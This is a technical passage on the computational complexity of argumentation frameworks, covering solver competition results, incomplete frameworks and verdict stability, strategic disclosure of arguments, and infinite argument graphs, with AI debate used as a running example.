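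A judge who requires a claim to be in every preferred extension is posing the hardest computational problem in the table. The grounded extension is a safe substitute that takes little computation, since every preferred extension contains it. But it can omit arguments that are in every preferred extension. In the patch debate, when J and K gave incompatible answers to B, A was in every preferred extension but the grounded extension was empty.

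### How many moves a dispute needs

Another measure of how hard it is to decide acceptance is the length of an exchange. For their immediate response disputes, in which the proponent may retract a failed line of defence and start again, Dunne and Bench-Capon measured this as the number of moves in the shortest possible dispute.

If the opening argument is defensible and the smallest admissible set containing it has r other members, the shortest successful defence takes exactly 2r moves. A proponent who plays only members of that set adds one with each reply, and once all r are in play the opponent has nothing left to attack. No defence can be shorter, because the proponent's commitments at the end form an admissible set, which must have at least r members besides the opening argument, and each of those took one attack and one reply to add.

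In the earlier eight-move dispute over x, the smallest such set was {x, u, w}, so four moves would have been enough.

Since r is smaller than the number of arguments n, a defensible argument always has a defence of at most 2(n − 1) moves. Finding that defence can still be hard, because deciding whether one exists is the problem of credulous acceptance, which is NP-complete.

Refuting an indefensible argument can take much longer. The formula with four clauses gives a small example, adapted from one that Dunne and Bench-Capon work through. The proponent opens with φ, and the dispute goes through four rounds:

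| Round | Arguments played, starting with the opponent | What the proponent has to give up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c₁, p, c₂, q, c₄ | p and q together |
| 2 | c₁, q, c₃ | q |
| 3 | c₁, p, c₂ | p |
| 4 | c₁ | nothing is left to give up, so the opponent wins |

In round 2 the proponent can answer c₃ only with p, which would rebuild the combination that failed in round 1. In round 3 the proponent can answer c₂ only with q, which failed in round 2. By round 4 both answers to c₁ have been ruled out. The dispute takes 15 moves, including the three retractions, to show that a formula with two variables cannot be true.

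Dunne and Bench-Capon proved that for some families of graphs, the number of moves needed grows exponentially with the number of arguments, even if the opponent finds the shortest refutation. They did it by turning disputes into logical proofs. Whenever the proponent retracts a combination, the proofs for earlier retractions can be used to prove that the combination cannot make every clause true. The finished dispute becomes a proof that the formula is false, with at most 2n + m more steps than the dispute has moves, where n is the number of variables and m the number of clauses.

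These proofs never use the cut rule, which lets a logician prove a lemma and then use it as a premise elsewhere. The logician Gerhard Gentzen showed that anything provable with cut is also provable without it. But Alasdair Urquhart found families of formulas whose proofs are short with cut and exponentially long without it. Immediate response disputes about those formulas cannot be short, because the translation would turn them into short proofs without cut, which do not exist.

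This bound applies to one set of rules, under which the proponent must start again from the opening argument after each retraction. Dunne and Bench-Capon concluded that letting the proponent back up only part of the way could shorten disputes by at most a polynomial factor. Rules that allow something like a lemma might shorten them far more on some graphs. But they think it unlikely that any reasonable protocol can settle every dispute in a polynomial number of moves, because its transcripts would then be short proofs for a coNP-complete problem. Their analysis also assumes that both players know the whole graph from the start, which real debaters seldom do.

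Capping the length of a debate under such rules favours the proponent. A defensible claim has a defence whose length is at most about twice the number of arguments, while refuting an indefensible claim may take longer than any practical cap allows. A judge who accepts every claim the opponent fails to refute in time will therefore accept some claims that no admissible set contains.

An AI debate can stay short by following a single line of argument, but it then relies on both sides to choose their best moves. Under grounded semantics, a judge who has the argument graph can avoid this reliance by computing whether an argument is accepted, without any debate.

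### Graphs that are easy to evaluate

The hard cases depend on particular patterns of attack, and many graphs lack them. Dvořák and Dunne list the effect of several restrictions. For preferred semantics they are as follows:

| Kind of graph | In at least one preferred extension? | In every preferred extension? |
|---|---|---|
| Any finite graph | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| No odd cycles | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
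| No even cycles | P | P |
| No cycles | P | P |
| Every attack mutual | P | P |
| Bipartite | P | P |

In a graph without even cycles, the grounded extension is the only preferred one, so computing it answers both acceptance questions. Under CF2 and stage semantics, deciding acceptance is as hard without even cycles as it is in general. The choices these semantics allow in odd cycles can still leave exponentially many combinations to search.

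Removing odd cycles helps less. Every preferred extension is then stable, so checking one becomes easy and sceptical acceptance drops from Π₂ᵖ to coNP. Credulous acceptance stays NP-complete, because the only cycles in the graph built from a formula are pairs of opposite claims, such as p and not-p, which have length two.

If every attack is mutual, any set of arguments without internal attacks defends itself. An argument is therefore in some preferred extension unless it attacks itself. An argument that does not attack itself is in every preferred extension if all its attackers attack themselves. Deciding acceptance under stable semantics remains hard on such graphs when self-attacks are allowed.

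A graph is bipartite if its arguments split into two sides and attacks run only between the sides. An algorithm can find the credulously accepted arguments by taking one side, deleting every argument that the arguments left on that side do not defend, and repeating until nothing changes. It then does the same for the other side. In the version of the patch debate where C and D attack each other, the sides are {A, C} and {B, D}. The algorithm deletes nothing from either side, so all four arguments are credulously accepted. If only D attacks C, the algorithm deletes C, then A, which C defended, and keeps B and D. In a bipartite graph, an argument is in every preferred extension exactly when none of its attackers is credulously accepted.

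When two debaters attack only each other's arguments, the graph is bipartite, and deciding whether a single argument can be accepted is easy. This guarantee no longer holds once a debater's own arguments conflict, as J and K did. Dvořák and Dunne show that credulous acceptance can be NP-hard even when removing one argument would make the graph bipartite. Even in a bipartite graph, it is NP-hard to decide whether two given arguments can be accepted together.

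Deciding acceptance is easier in graphs that are nearly free of cycles. Suppose removing k arguments would break every cycle. A program can try each way of labelling those k arguments in, out or undecided, work out the remaining labels from them, and keep the results that obey the labelling rules. This takes 3ᵏ trials, each quick. When C and D attack each other in the patch debate, removing C is enough, and the three trials give the three complete extensions. With five such arguments there would be 243 trials, regardless of the graph's size.

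Treewidth, a more general measure of structure, measures how far a graph is from being a tree. Acceptance is efficient to decide when treewidth is small, but treewidth is large in any graph with dense attacks. If each of 50 arguments attacks each of 50 others, the treewidth is 50, although the pattern is very simple.

Clique-width measures this kind of simplicity. It is the number of colours needed to build a graph from single coloured points by joining pieces, changing one colour into another, and drawing arrows from all points of one colour to all points of another. The graph with 50 attackers and 50 targets needs only two colours.

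In *Structure-Aware Encodings of Argumentation Properties for Clique-width*, Mahmood, Hecher and colleagues (2025) translate acceptance problems into logical formulas while keeping the clique-width within a constant factor. For a graph with n arguments and clique-width k, acceptance under stable and complete semantics and credulous acceptance under preferred semantics take time 2 to a multiple of k, times a polynomial in n. For sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics, the exponent is itself exponential in k. Ignoring the constants, a width of 5 gives a factor of 2⁵ = 32 for the easier problems and 2³², about four billion, for the harder one. They also show that no algorithm can be much faster if the exponential time hypothesis holds, a standard assumption that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case.

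### What current solvers can do

Worst-case difficulty is a poor guide to typical difficulty, so programmers test their solvers against each other every two years in the International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA). *ICCMA 2025* (Wallner, 2026) gives the final results of the latest round, announced in February 2026. Most leading solvers translate in the other direction, from graphs to formulas, so that they can use satisfiability software. For stable semantics, the formula has one variable per argument. For each attack, a clause forbids accepting both arguments, and for each argument, a clause requires accepting it or at least one of its attackers. The solutions are exactly the stable extensions. Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics has no efficient translation of this kind, so solvers call the satisfiability software repeatedly.

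Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner, in *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*, report the scores for 322 graphs, each with at least 100 arguments. Solvers had 20 minutes of processor time and 32 gigabytes of memory per graph. The score is the average time in seconds, with 2,400 seconds for a graph that a solver failed to finish, so it also limits how many failures there can have been:

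| Question | Best solver | Average score | Graphs solved, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| In some stable extension? | Fudge | 72.9 | 313 of 322 |
| In some complete or preferred extension? | μ-toksia | 88.2 | 311 of 322 |
| In every stable extension? | Fudge | 103.2 | 309 of 322 |
| In every preferred extension? | μ-toksia | 127.2 | 305 of 322 |

The order matches the theory, but the gaps are small. Most of the graphs came from the same families as in the previous round. *ICCMA 2023*, by Järvisalo, Lehtonen and Niskanen, reports that the 329 graphs in that round had between 100 and 2.5 million arguments, averaging about 30,000. At least one solver handled 314 of them for credulous acceptance under complete semantics and 303 for sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics.

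Size was a poor guide to difficulty. Graphs in one family had 3,875 to 89,425 arguments, and for each of the four questions in the table, at least one solver managed every graph the organisers had picked from that family. Yet on second-level problems such as acceptance under stage semantics, there were graphs with only a few hundred arguments that no solver managed.

The good results for sceptical preferred acceptance are partly due to the choice of graphs. In the 2023 competition's track for approximate methods, a program called harper++ computed only the grounded extension and answered "yes" if the argument was in it. This was right in 300 of the 303 cases with a known answer. The correct answer was "no" in 271 of them, so always answering "no" would also have done well. On credulous acceptance, where harper++ answered "yes" unless the grounded extension attacked the argument, it was right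 in only 220 of 314 cases.

Kuhlmann and Thimm built the generator described in *The KWT Benchmark Generator for ICCMA 2025* to prevent such shortcuts. Its graphs are designed to have an empty grounded extension, no stable extension, and many arguments that belong to every preferred extension but not to any easily computed core. The 2025 competition included up to 30 of these graphs, too few to dominate the averages.

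The competition graphs come mainly from random generators, planning problems, traffic networks and collections of logical rules. Nobody chose them to resemble debates, so the results don't show how hard a large debate would be. But a graph drawn from an actual transcript is likely to be small. Twenty arguments form about a million sets, few enough for a computer to check them all.

A judge may also want an updated verdict after every statement. In a separate track of the 2023 competition, solvers had to answer 16 queries about a graph, process 32 additions or deletions, and answer again, for 64 rounds within the same 20 minutes. The best average score for credulous acceptance under complete semantics was 513 seconds, compared with 144 for a single query on a fixed graph. By 2025 the best score on changing graphs had fallen to 355 seconds, although the two competitions used different graphs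 and machines.

### Building the graph

All these figures apply only when the arguments and attacks are already given. Dvořák and Dunne separate three tasks: constructing the graph, evaluating it, and drawing conclusions from the accepted arguments. Depending on the logic or language used to state the arguments, the first and third tasks can take more computation than evaluation.

The 2023 competition included problems in assumption-based argumentation, where a program receives a list of assumptions and rules instead of a finished attack graph. One entrant, AcbAr, translated each problem into an attack graph and passed it to μ-toksia, an excellent graph solver. Another, ASPforABA, searched sets of assumptions directly without constructing the arguments. On credulous acceptance under complete semantics, AcbAr solved 221 of 400 problems and ASPforABA solved 381. The two programs differ in other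 ways as well, but the results suggest that μ-toksia's strength as a solver did not make up for having to build the graph.

Ordinary debates don't start from a list of rules, so somebody has to find an argument such as D, and checking whether it undermines C may take further investigation. The complexity classes in the table don't account for this work.

The number of possible arguments can also be enormous. Suppose the database has 30 on/off settings, and someone could argue that the patch fails under any given combination of them. That makes more than a billion possible objections to A. The procedure for the grounded extension is efficient relative to the size of the graph, but that helps little when the graph is this large. If a debater can spot the one combination that fails, the judge doesn't have to search for it. If neither debater can, the objection is in the full graph but missing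 from the transcript graph, which remains trivial to evaluate. If the full graph is infinite, even grounded acceptance can be undecidable. Xu and Luo (2026) note this in *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks* for graphs in which each argument has only finitely many attackers.

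## Verdicts when arguments are missing

A judge can label every argument in a transcript graph correctly and still reach a verdict that the next argument would reverse. The judge can anticipate some of these arguments. For example, anyone who hears that an analyser checked concurrent writes can ask whether it ran on the current code, even before looking up the version number. The judge can then treat D as a possible argument and work out the verdict on A with and without it.

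### Graphs with uncertain parts

An incomplete framework is an attack graph in which some arguments and attacks are certain and others are uncertain. A completion includes some of the uncertain parts and leaves out the rest, which gives an ordinary attack graph. An attack can appear in a completion only if both of its arguments do. Twenty uncertain arguments give about a million completions, and each additional uncertain argument doubles the number.

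An argument may be uncertain because nobody has checked the facts it depends on, as with argument D. In *Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, Baumeister, Järvisalo and colleagues point out that uncertainty also arises because people rarely state all their premises, so two listeners may reconstruct different arguments from the same words. They also describe how to merge the graphs of people who disagree, treating whatever appears in every graph as certain and the rest as uncertain. If three judges merged their graphs of the same debate, each judge's own graph would be one of the completions.

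An argument is possibly accepted if it is accepted in at least one completion, and necessarily accepted if it is accepted in all of them. Since a judge can also be credulous or sceptical about extensions, there are four questions to ask about A:

| | In at least one completion | In every completion |
|---|---|---|
| In at least one extension | Could A turn out to be defensible? | Is A defensible however the uncertainty is settled? |
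| In every extension | Could A turn out to be beyond dispute? | Is A beyond dispute however the uncertainty is settled? |

If the answer to the top left question is "no", A cannot be accepted. If the answer to the bottom right question is "yes", A is certain to be accepted. In the merged graph of the three judges, a "yes" to the bottom right question means that all three accept A under the sceptical policy. But all three might accept A even if the answer is "no", because some completions combine one judge's attacks with another's in a way no single judge would endorse.

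### Stable verdicts

*Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (Mailly and Rossit, 2020) defines when the verdict on an argument A is stable. It assumes a finite graph of every argument that could come up, in which the arguments stated so far are certain and the others are uncertain. A completion keeps all the certain arguments and any selection of the uncertain ones. The verdict is stable if A is accepted in every completion or in none. A program can check this if somebody supplies the full graph.

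Odekerken, Borg and Bex (2023), in *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks*, also allow uncertain attacks and distinguish all three labels. They call A stable only if it has the same label in every completion. The two definitions can give different results. If B is the only certain objection to A, then A is out. But if somebody might also produce an argument C, and B and C would attack each other, then A is undecided under grounded semantics in the completion that includes C. A is not accepted either way, so its status is stable for Mailly and Rossit but not for Odekerken and colleagues. The coarser definition is enough for someone who will install the patch only if A is accepted. The finer one suits an investigator who would drop the case if A were out but keep looking if it were undecided.

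In the patch debate, suppose A, B and C are certain and D is uncertain. This gives two completions, one with D and one without. A is in without D and out with it, so the verdict on A is unstable.

Now add a certain argument against D:

- V: The code that handles writes did not change between the two versions.

If nothing can attack V, then D is out even in the completion that contains it. C and A are in whether or not D is present, so A is stable, and the judge no longer needs to know which version the analyser checked.

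V might have a weakness of its own, however. Suppose someone may be able to argue this:

- U: The comparison of the two versions left out a library that the code for writes depends on.

With both D and U uncertain, there are four completions:

| | U is absent | U is present |
|---|---|---|
| D is absent | A is in | A is in |
| D is present | A is in | A is out |

The table shows that A fails only if D and U are both available. A is accepted in the other three of the four completions, but its probability of being accepted is not necessarily 75%, because the graph doesn't include how likely each completion is.

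### Which questions are worth asking

Odekerken and colleagues call an uncertain part relevant if settling it may be needed to make the verdict stable. They consider every way of settling some of the uncertain parts that makes A stable with a given label, and keep only the minimal ones, where leaving any settled part open would mean A was no longer stable with that label. A part is relevant if at least one of these minimal ways settles it.

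In the table, establishing that either D or U is absent makes A stable. Both are relevant, but one finding is enough. A judge could begin with whichever is easier to check, which is probably D, using the version number in the analyser's log. If the analyser ran on the current code, the judge can stop; otherwise, the judge has to investigate U.

Xiong and Zhang (2025), in *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments*, define a stricter notion: a step is strongly relevant if no stable outcome of the desired kind is possible without it. Their definition is for sets of arguments, but it also applies to the verdict on A. Showing that D is absent is not strongly relevant to accepting A, because showing that U is absent would also be enough. A stable rejection of A requires showing that D and U are both present, so each of these steps is strongly relevant.

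Odekerken and colleagues prove that relevance has a simpler test. Adding an uncertain part is relevant to a label if all the other parts can be settled so that A has the label when the part is present and lacks it when the part is absent. For removal to be relevant, A must instead have the label when the part is absent and lack it when the part is present.

This test leads to a stopping rule, which is to stop when no relevant part remains. Suppose that two completions give A different labels. Changing one uncertain part at a time turns the first completion into the second. At some step the label of A changes, and the part changed at that step is relevant. So if no part is relevant, all completions give A the same label. Conversely, if a part is relevant, there are two completions that differ only in that part and give A different labels, so the verdict is not stable. Xiong and Zhang prove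 the corresponding result for sets of arguments.

Irrelevant parts also stay irrelevant as the judge settles others, because each answer only rules out possible completions. The judge can therefore ignore the irrelevant parts permanently, unless somebody adds a new possible argument to the list.

Mailly and Rossit suggest using stability in negotiation. A negotiator whose preferred offer depends on an argument that can no longer be accepted should switch to another offer. An AI debater could resign for the same reason.

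### Reporting fraud to the Dutch police

The Netherlands Police use this rule in an online system for people who think a seller has cheated them. The system went online in September 2019 and had hundreds of users a day. In the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*, Daphne Odekerken gives the example of Tom, who paid for a tuba that never arrived. This suggests a scam, but the postal company may have had problems with the delivery, so the system has to work out which questions to ask him.

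The system has 43 rules for building arguments, tracks seven possible conclusions, and can ask about 30 facts. The person first describes what happened in ordinary language, and a program extracts whatever facts it can recognise. The system then checks whether all seven conclusions are stable. If they are not, it goes through the facts in an order that police experts have fixed and asks about the first one that is relevant to at least one conclusion. Each answer may make further questions unnecessary. The conversation ends when all seven are stable.

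There are more than a billion ways to answer 30 yes-or-no questions, and checking stability exactly is hard in the worst case. Odekerken and colleagues therefore developed a fast approximate method. It never classifies an unstable conclusion as stable, so it won't end the questioning too early, but it sometimes misses that a conclusion is already stable, which can lead to an unnecessary question. This is also the safer kind of error for an AI debate, since an unnecessary round usually does less harm than a wrong verdict.

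The police system shows that the stopping rule is practical when experts can write down the possible facts and rules in advance. The seven conclusions can still be wrong if a citizen gives a false answer or the experts overlooked an exception.

### Why stability is often harder to decide than acceptance

Odekerken and colleagues worked out the cost of each problem, partly from earlier results. Two more complexity classes appear here. Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there an x such that for every y the two pass a quick test?", which is the reverse of the order in Π₂ᵖ. Σ₃ᵖ adds a third alternation. Each problem below is complete for the class shown:

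| Semantics and policy | Is A accepted in one given graph? | Is A accepted in every completion? | Is an uncertain part relevant to accepting A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P | coNP | NP |
| Complete, every extension | P | coNP | NP |
| Complete, at least one extension | NP | Π₂ᵖ | Σ₂ᵖ |
| Stable, at least one extension | NP | Π₂ᵖ | Σ₂ᵖ |
| Stable, every extension | coNP | coNP | Σ₂ᵖ |
| Preferred, at least one extension | NP | Π₂ᵖ | Σ₂ᵖ |
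| Preferred, every extension | Π₂ᵖ | Π₂ᵖ | Σ₃ᵖ |

A verdict is stable if it holds in every completion. Under grounded semantics each completion is quick to evaluate, but there may be exponentially many of them. A single completion in which A fails is a short counterexample, so the problem is in coNP. For credulous acceptance, the question is whether every completion has an extension that contains A. Combining "for every" with "there is" moves the problem up a level in the polynomial hierarchy. For sceptical acceptance under stable semantics, A must be in every extension of every completion. The two "for every" conditions can be checked in one search, so the problem is no harder than for a single completion. The same is true of sceptical preferred acceptance, which also already begins with "for every".

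Testing whether an uncertain part is relevant means looking for a way of settling the other parts, then checking acceptance with and without the uncertain part. Under sceptical preferred acceptance, each check combines "for every admissible set" with "there is a larger one that contains it". The search for a way of settling the other parts puts another "there is" in front, which raises the problem to the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, Σ₃ᵖ.

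A translation from logical formulas shows why even the grounded case is hard. In Baumeister, Neugebauer and Rothe's *Credulous and Skeptical Acceptance in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks*, an uncertain argument represents a variable, and its presence means that the variable is true. Take the earlier formula:

(p or q) and (not p or q) and (p or not q)

This time p and q are uncertain, and p attacks not-p and q attacks not-q, with no attacks in return. Not-p is out if p is present and in if p is absent, because nothing else attacks it. The same holds for not-q, so each of the four completions fixes the values of both variables, which determine the labels of the clause arguments and φ. φ is in only when p and q are both present. With the fourth clause, (not p or not q), φ is out in all four completions. In general, φ is out in every completion exactly when the formula cannot be true, so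 a fast test for this kind of stability would also solve a coNP-complete problem.

None of these graphs contains a cycle. If debaters can attack only earlier statements, every transcript is easy to evaluate, but it can still be hard to check whether missing arguments could change the verdict.

In practice, programs can work much faster than by trying every completion. Baumeister and colleagues translate each problem at the first level of difficulty into a single call to satisfiability software. For harder problems, their program proposes a solution, looks for a counterexample, and uses it to rule out similar solutions before trying again. They found this effective in extensive tests.

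### Checking a whole position

A judge can also ask about a whole set of arguments, such as {A, C}, instead of A alone. Xiong and Zhang study whether such a set stays an extension in every completion, and which uncertain parts affect the answer. This question is useful when a debater has committed to a position and needs to find what could defeat it.

Deciding whether a given set of arguments could be accepted is often much easier than deciding whether a single argument could be. To learn whether A could be accepted, a program may have to search for a set that defends it. When the set is given, the program only has to check it. For example, an uncertain attack on a member of the set can affect admissibility only if the set has no certain attack on the attacker. If {A, C} already attacked D, an attack from D on C would be harmless. Xiong and Zhang give polynomial-time tests of this kind for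 admissible, complete and stable sets. For preferred extensions the problem remains Σ₂ᵖ-complete, because the program must also rule out larger admissible sets.

They leave the exact computational complexity open for the grounded extension, which is built up from unattacked arguments. If C certainly attacks D and D may attack C back, {C} is a complete extension in both cases, but it is the grounded extension only if D does not attack back. An uncertain attack that is irrelevant under complete semantics can therefore matter under grounded semantics.

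For these purposes, uncertainty about which arguments exist can be treated as uncertainty about which attacks exist. We can treat an uncertain argument, such as D, as certain to be present and add a second argument that nothing attacks, but which may or may not attack D. If it does attack D, then D is permanently defeated and has no more effect than if it were absent. Not knowing whether anyone can raise D is therefore much like knowing that someone will, but not knowing whether a decisive reply exists.

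### Arguments that debaters withhold

Debaters may fail to state an argument because they have not found it, as with the obfuscated arguments that Buhl and colleagues describe, or because they know it and choose to withhold it. If the developers ran the tests on concurrent writes and the patch failed, a proponent who knows this has no reason to say so. The opponent would use the result, but has to find out about it first. Competition between debaters therefore brings out withheld arguments only when the side that benefits can discover them.

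Some researchers ask which rules would give debaters a reason to disclose their arguments. This is a question of mechanism design, which Rahwan and Larson describe as choosing the rules of a game so that self-interested players behave in a desired way. In *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé study participants who each want one particular argument accepted. In the basic setting, everyone decides at the same time which arguments to reveal, and the judge computes the grounded extension of the revealed arguments. The procedure is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by being dishonest, whatever the others do. Whether it is strategy-proof depends on the shape of the argument graph.

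In the grounded game, hiding an argument helps the proponent of A only if revealing it would give the opponent a new move. The opponent's moves are always an odd number of attacks away from A. A direct objection is one attack away, an attack on a reply to that objection is three away, and so on. If no odd-length chain of attacks leads from an argument to A, the opponent can never use that argument, so the proponent loses nothing by revealing it.

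The proponent can therefore safely reveal H, the stress test, because H attacks B, which attacks A. Revealing D is riskier, because D attacks C, which defends A by attacking B. If A depends on C and the proponent knows that the analyser ran on an older version, revealing D would lose the proponent the debate. An honest participant may well know such arguments, so a judge cannot assume that the grounded procedure rewards openness.

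This reasoning covers only hidden arguments. A proponent with no answer to B could also invent an analyser report, and if nobody can refute it, A is in. Earlier work had assumed that participants could hide arguments but not lie, and Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé also gave the first analysis of lying.

A dishonest debater may find it hard to decide which arguments to reveal. If all the other arguments are known, the debater's private arguments are the uncertain parts of an incomplete framework, and the debater has to find a completion in which argument A is accepted. This problem, called possible acceptance, is NP-complete even under grounded semantics. But a debater with only ten private arguments could try all 1,024 combinations.

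When debaters take turns, revealing an argument can also help the other side construct a new one. In Prakken's setting, where information arrives during the dispute, revealing R made T possible. A proponent with another answer to B would do better to use it instead of R, even if R is true.

### Debating before an unpredictable judge

Debaters may know all the arguments and still not know which attacks the judge will recognise. Grossi and van der Hoek (2012), in *Uncertainty in Abstract Argument Games*, model this by giving each possible graph a probability. In their example, a witness says she saw the defendant leave the scene of a crime. One objection is that she is short-sighted, and the reply is that she was wearing glasses. Another objection is that it was dark and she was too far away. The lawyers think the judge may see the matter in three ways:

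| Probability | Objections to the testimony that the judge recognises | Does the judge think the glasses answer the point about eyesight? | Testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Darkness and distance | Yes | out |
| 50% | Eyesight | Yes | in |
| 40% | Eyesight | No | out |

The testimony is in the grounded extension with probability 0.5. If the lawyers learn the judge's view before they start, they can play the ordinary grounded game on the right graph, and the proponent wins with probability 0.5. Grossi and van der Hoek prove that, in this setting, the proponent's probability of winning always equals the argument's probability of being in the grounded extension.

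If the judge's view stays hidden, the debate's result can differ from the verdict the testimony deserves. The opponent can raise only one objection to the testimony. Darkness and distance would succeed only 10% of the time. Eyesight is the better choice, but once the proponent mentions the glasses, it succeeds only with the 40% of judges who reject that reply. The proponent therefore wins with probability 0.6, although the testimony deserves acceptance with probability 0.5.

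The missing 10% comes from judges who would have accepted the objection that the opponent had to give up. If the opponent could raise both objections, the proponent's chance would fall back to 0.5. Grossi and van der Hoek conjecture that letting players state several arguments at once would fix the game in general. Their model also assumes that both sides assign the same probabilities to the graphs, but two AI debaters with different information might not.

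A debate that follows one line of rebuttal has the same weakness. A strong opponent will choose the attack most likely to persuade the judge, so a sound objection may never come up if another seems more likely to work.

### Nobody can list every possible argument

The main objection to using formal stability in AI debate is that it requires a list of the missing arguments. Mailly and Rossit assume a finite universe of arguments, and Odekerken and colleagues assume a finite set of uncertain parts. Open-ended language has no such list. If the judge doesn't think to ask about the version number, D is not among the uncertain arguments, and the formal test will classify A as stable.

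Adding an entry to the list for "an objection that nobody has thought of" doesn't help. If this entry may attack A and nothing attacks the entry, then A can never be stably in, and the judge can never stop with a verdict in its favour. Without the entry, the judge can stop, but only by assuming that the list is complete.

One reply is to restrict debates to subjects for which a good list exists, as the Dutch police do with their 30 facts. For software patches, engineers could list the known ways tests mislead, much as the LARA language requires answers to set questions about experiments. They would have to extend the list whenever a patch failed for a new reason, and it would be least complete for new kinds of work, where people most need help with supervision.

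Another reply is that an incomplete list of arguments can still show that a verdict is unstable. Every completion of a short list remains possible after more uncertain arguments are added, since the additions may all turn out to be absent. So if the verdict is unstable on the short list, it is unstable on the longer one too. A judge who finds a relevant question therefore has a good reason to continue, however much is missing from the list. A finding that no relevant questions remain is less reliable when the list is incomplete, because a missing argument could still change the verdict.

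A judge might ask each debater which facts, if true, would change the verdict, and then have somebody check them. The losing side has a strong incentive to name such facts. But it can't name an objection it hasn't found, so the judge may have to estimate from past debates how often further rounds change the outcome.

Finally, the list does not have to include every possible argument. If A is in because C answers B, new arguments matter only if they can lead to a successful attack on A or C. This narrows the search, but a claim like "the patch is safe" is still open to an objection for every way the patch could fail. Rejecting that claim can require a much smaller search. If the opponent produces the script that corrupts the database, the judge only has to consider what could be wrong with the script.

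## Exchanges in which every argument has a reply

If every answer to an objection can be met with another objection, no list of missing arguments can be complete. The full graph of arguments is then infinite, and several results about finite graphs no longer hold. An exchange may never end unless someone stops it, and whoever does may decide who wins by choosing when to stop.

### An endless chain of rebuttals

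Suppose the proponent of the patch relies on an analyser. The opponent replies that the analyser may be faulty. The proponent answers that a second program tested the analyser and found no fault, the opponent replies that the second program may be faulty, and so on forever. In the resulting sequence of arguments a₀, a₁, a₂, …, each argument after the first attacks the one before it.

Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty, and a cautious judge leaves the whole chain undecided.

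The even-numbered arguments {a₀, a₂, a₄, …} do not attack one another, and together they attack every odd-numbered argument, since a₂ attacks a₁, a₄ attacks a₃, and so on. They therefore form a stable extension, which accepts the proponent's whole case. The odd-numbered arguments form another, which accepts the opponent's whole case, because a₁ attacks a₀, a₃ attacks a₂, and so on.

The chain has no cycles, but the theorem that graphs without cycles give definite verdicts holds only for finite graphs.

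If the chain stops after some argument aₙ, the verdict is definite and favours whoever spoke last, as in any finite unbranched chain. The judge rejects the patch in a debate of 1,000 statements and accepts it in a debate of 1,001. Longer debates do not bring the judge closer to an answer, because each added argument reverses the verdict.

The argument games do not help either, since neither player ever runs out of moves and someone has to decide who wins an endless game. Counting it as a loss for the proponent of a₀ agrees with grounded semantics, which does not accept a₀. Counting it as a win agrees with credulous acceptance under preferred semantics, because the proponent's moves form an admissible set.

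### Graphs in which each argument has finitely many attackers

A graph is finitary if each argument has finitely many attackers, even if the graph itself is infinite. The endless chain is finitary because each argument has one attacker.

Dung proved that in a finitary graph, where each argument has finitely many attackers, every member of the grounded extension enters at some finite stage. Suppose the arguments accepted at the finite stages together defend x. Then each attacker of x is answered by an argument that entered at some finite stage. Since x has finitely many attackers, we can choose one answer to each and find the latest stage at which any of them entered. x enters at the stage after that, so nothing is left to add after the finite stages.

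If an argument is in the grounded extension, a judge who can list the attackers of any argument will eventually find this out, but if it is not, the judge may compute forever. Xu and Luo show that the same is true of the simpler question of whether the grounded extension contains any arguments. They prove this by turning the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program ever stops and which no program can answer in every case, into a question about a graph of arguments. For each number s, the graph has an argument with only one possible attacker, which also attacks itself. That attacker attacks the argument unless the program stops within s steps. Anyone can check a single attack by running the program for s steps, but the grounded extension is non-empty only if the program stops at some point.

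An argument is credulously accepted if some admissible set contains it. *Complexity in Finitary Argumentation (Extended Version)* (Andrews and San Mauro, 2025) shows that in finitary graphs, where each argument has finitely many attackers, a finite search can establish that no such set exists but may never establish that one does. To defend an argument, a searcher has to choose an answer to each attacker, then an answer to each attacker of those answers, and so on, with finitely many options at every step. If for every finite depth some sequence of choices survives that far, König's lemma guarantees a single sequence that survives forever, which gives an admissible set containing the argument. So if there is no such set, all attempts fail by some finite depth.

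In the endless chain, the opening argument is outside the grounded extension but inside an admissible set. The judge never gets either kind of confirmation, because even after a million statements, the judge can't rule out that the next one will have no reply.

For some questions, even the judge's provisional answer may have to change many times. Andrews and San Mauro add objections that attack themselves to the endless chain. Each objection also attacks two neighbouring arguments in the chain, and only the objection itself attacks it. Suppose one attacks a₁₀₀ and a₁₀₁. Anyone who accepts an earlier argument must also accept every second argument after it, which includes either a₁₀₀ or a₁₀₁, and nobody can defend either. The opening argument is therefore indefensible because of an objection a hundred steps away, although arguments further along are still defensible. If such objections keep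 appearing forever, no argument in the chain is defensible, but if they stop, every argument after the last of them is, and no finite part of the chain shows whether they stop.

Andrews and San Mauro think such approximations are about the best one can hope for, because at any point a reasoner has seen only a finite part of an infinite graph. Without the finitary condition, even these approximations are usually unattainable.

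### Exchanges that always end but have no maximum length

An argument with infinitely many attackers may enter the grounded extension only after all the finite stages. Let r be the claim that the patch works however many processes write at once. For each number n, the opponent can object that the patch fails with n processes. Each objection has one answer, and the answers take longer to establish as n grows. Nothing attacks the answer to objection 1. The answer to objection 2 has an attacker, which has a reply that nothing attacks. The answer to objection 3 is followed by a chain of four further arguments, the answer to objection 4 by a chain of six, and so on.

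The answer to objection n then enters the grounded extension at stage n. After any finite stage, infinitely many objections still have no accepted answer, so r is not yet in the extension. After all the finite stages, every objection has an accepted answer, and r enters at the next stage.

Andrews and San Mauro (2025), in *On the Complexity of the Grounded Semantics for Infinite Argumentation Frameworks*, build graphs of this kind from trees and determine how many stages the procedure can take. Dung had noticed that it can continue past the finite stages but left open how far. Mathematicians number these later stages with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite. If a program can compute which arguments attack which, the procedure may need any number of stages up to the first ordinal that no program can describe, but no more. Deciding grounded acceptance, the easy case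 in finite graphs, then becomes as hard as deciding acceptance under the other main semantics.

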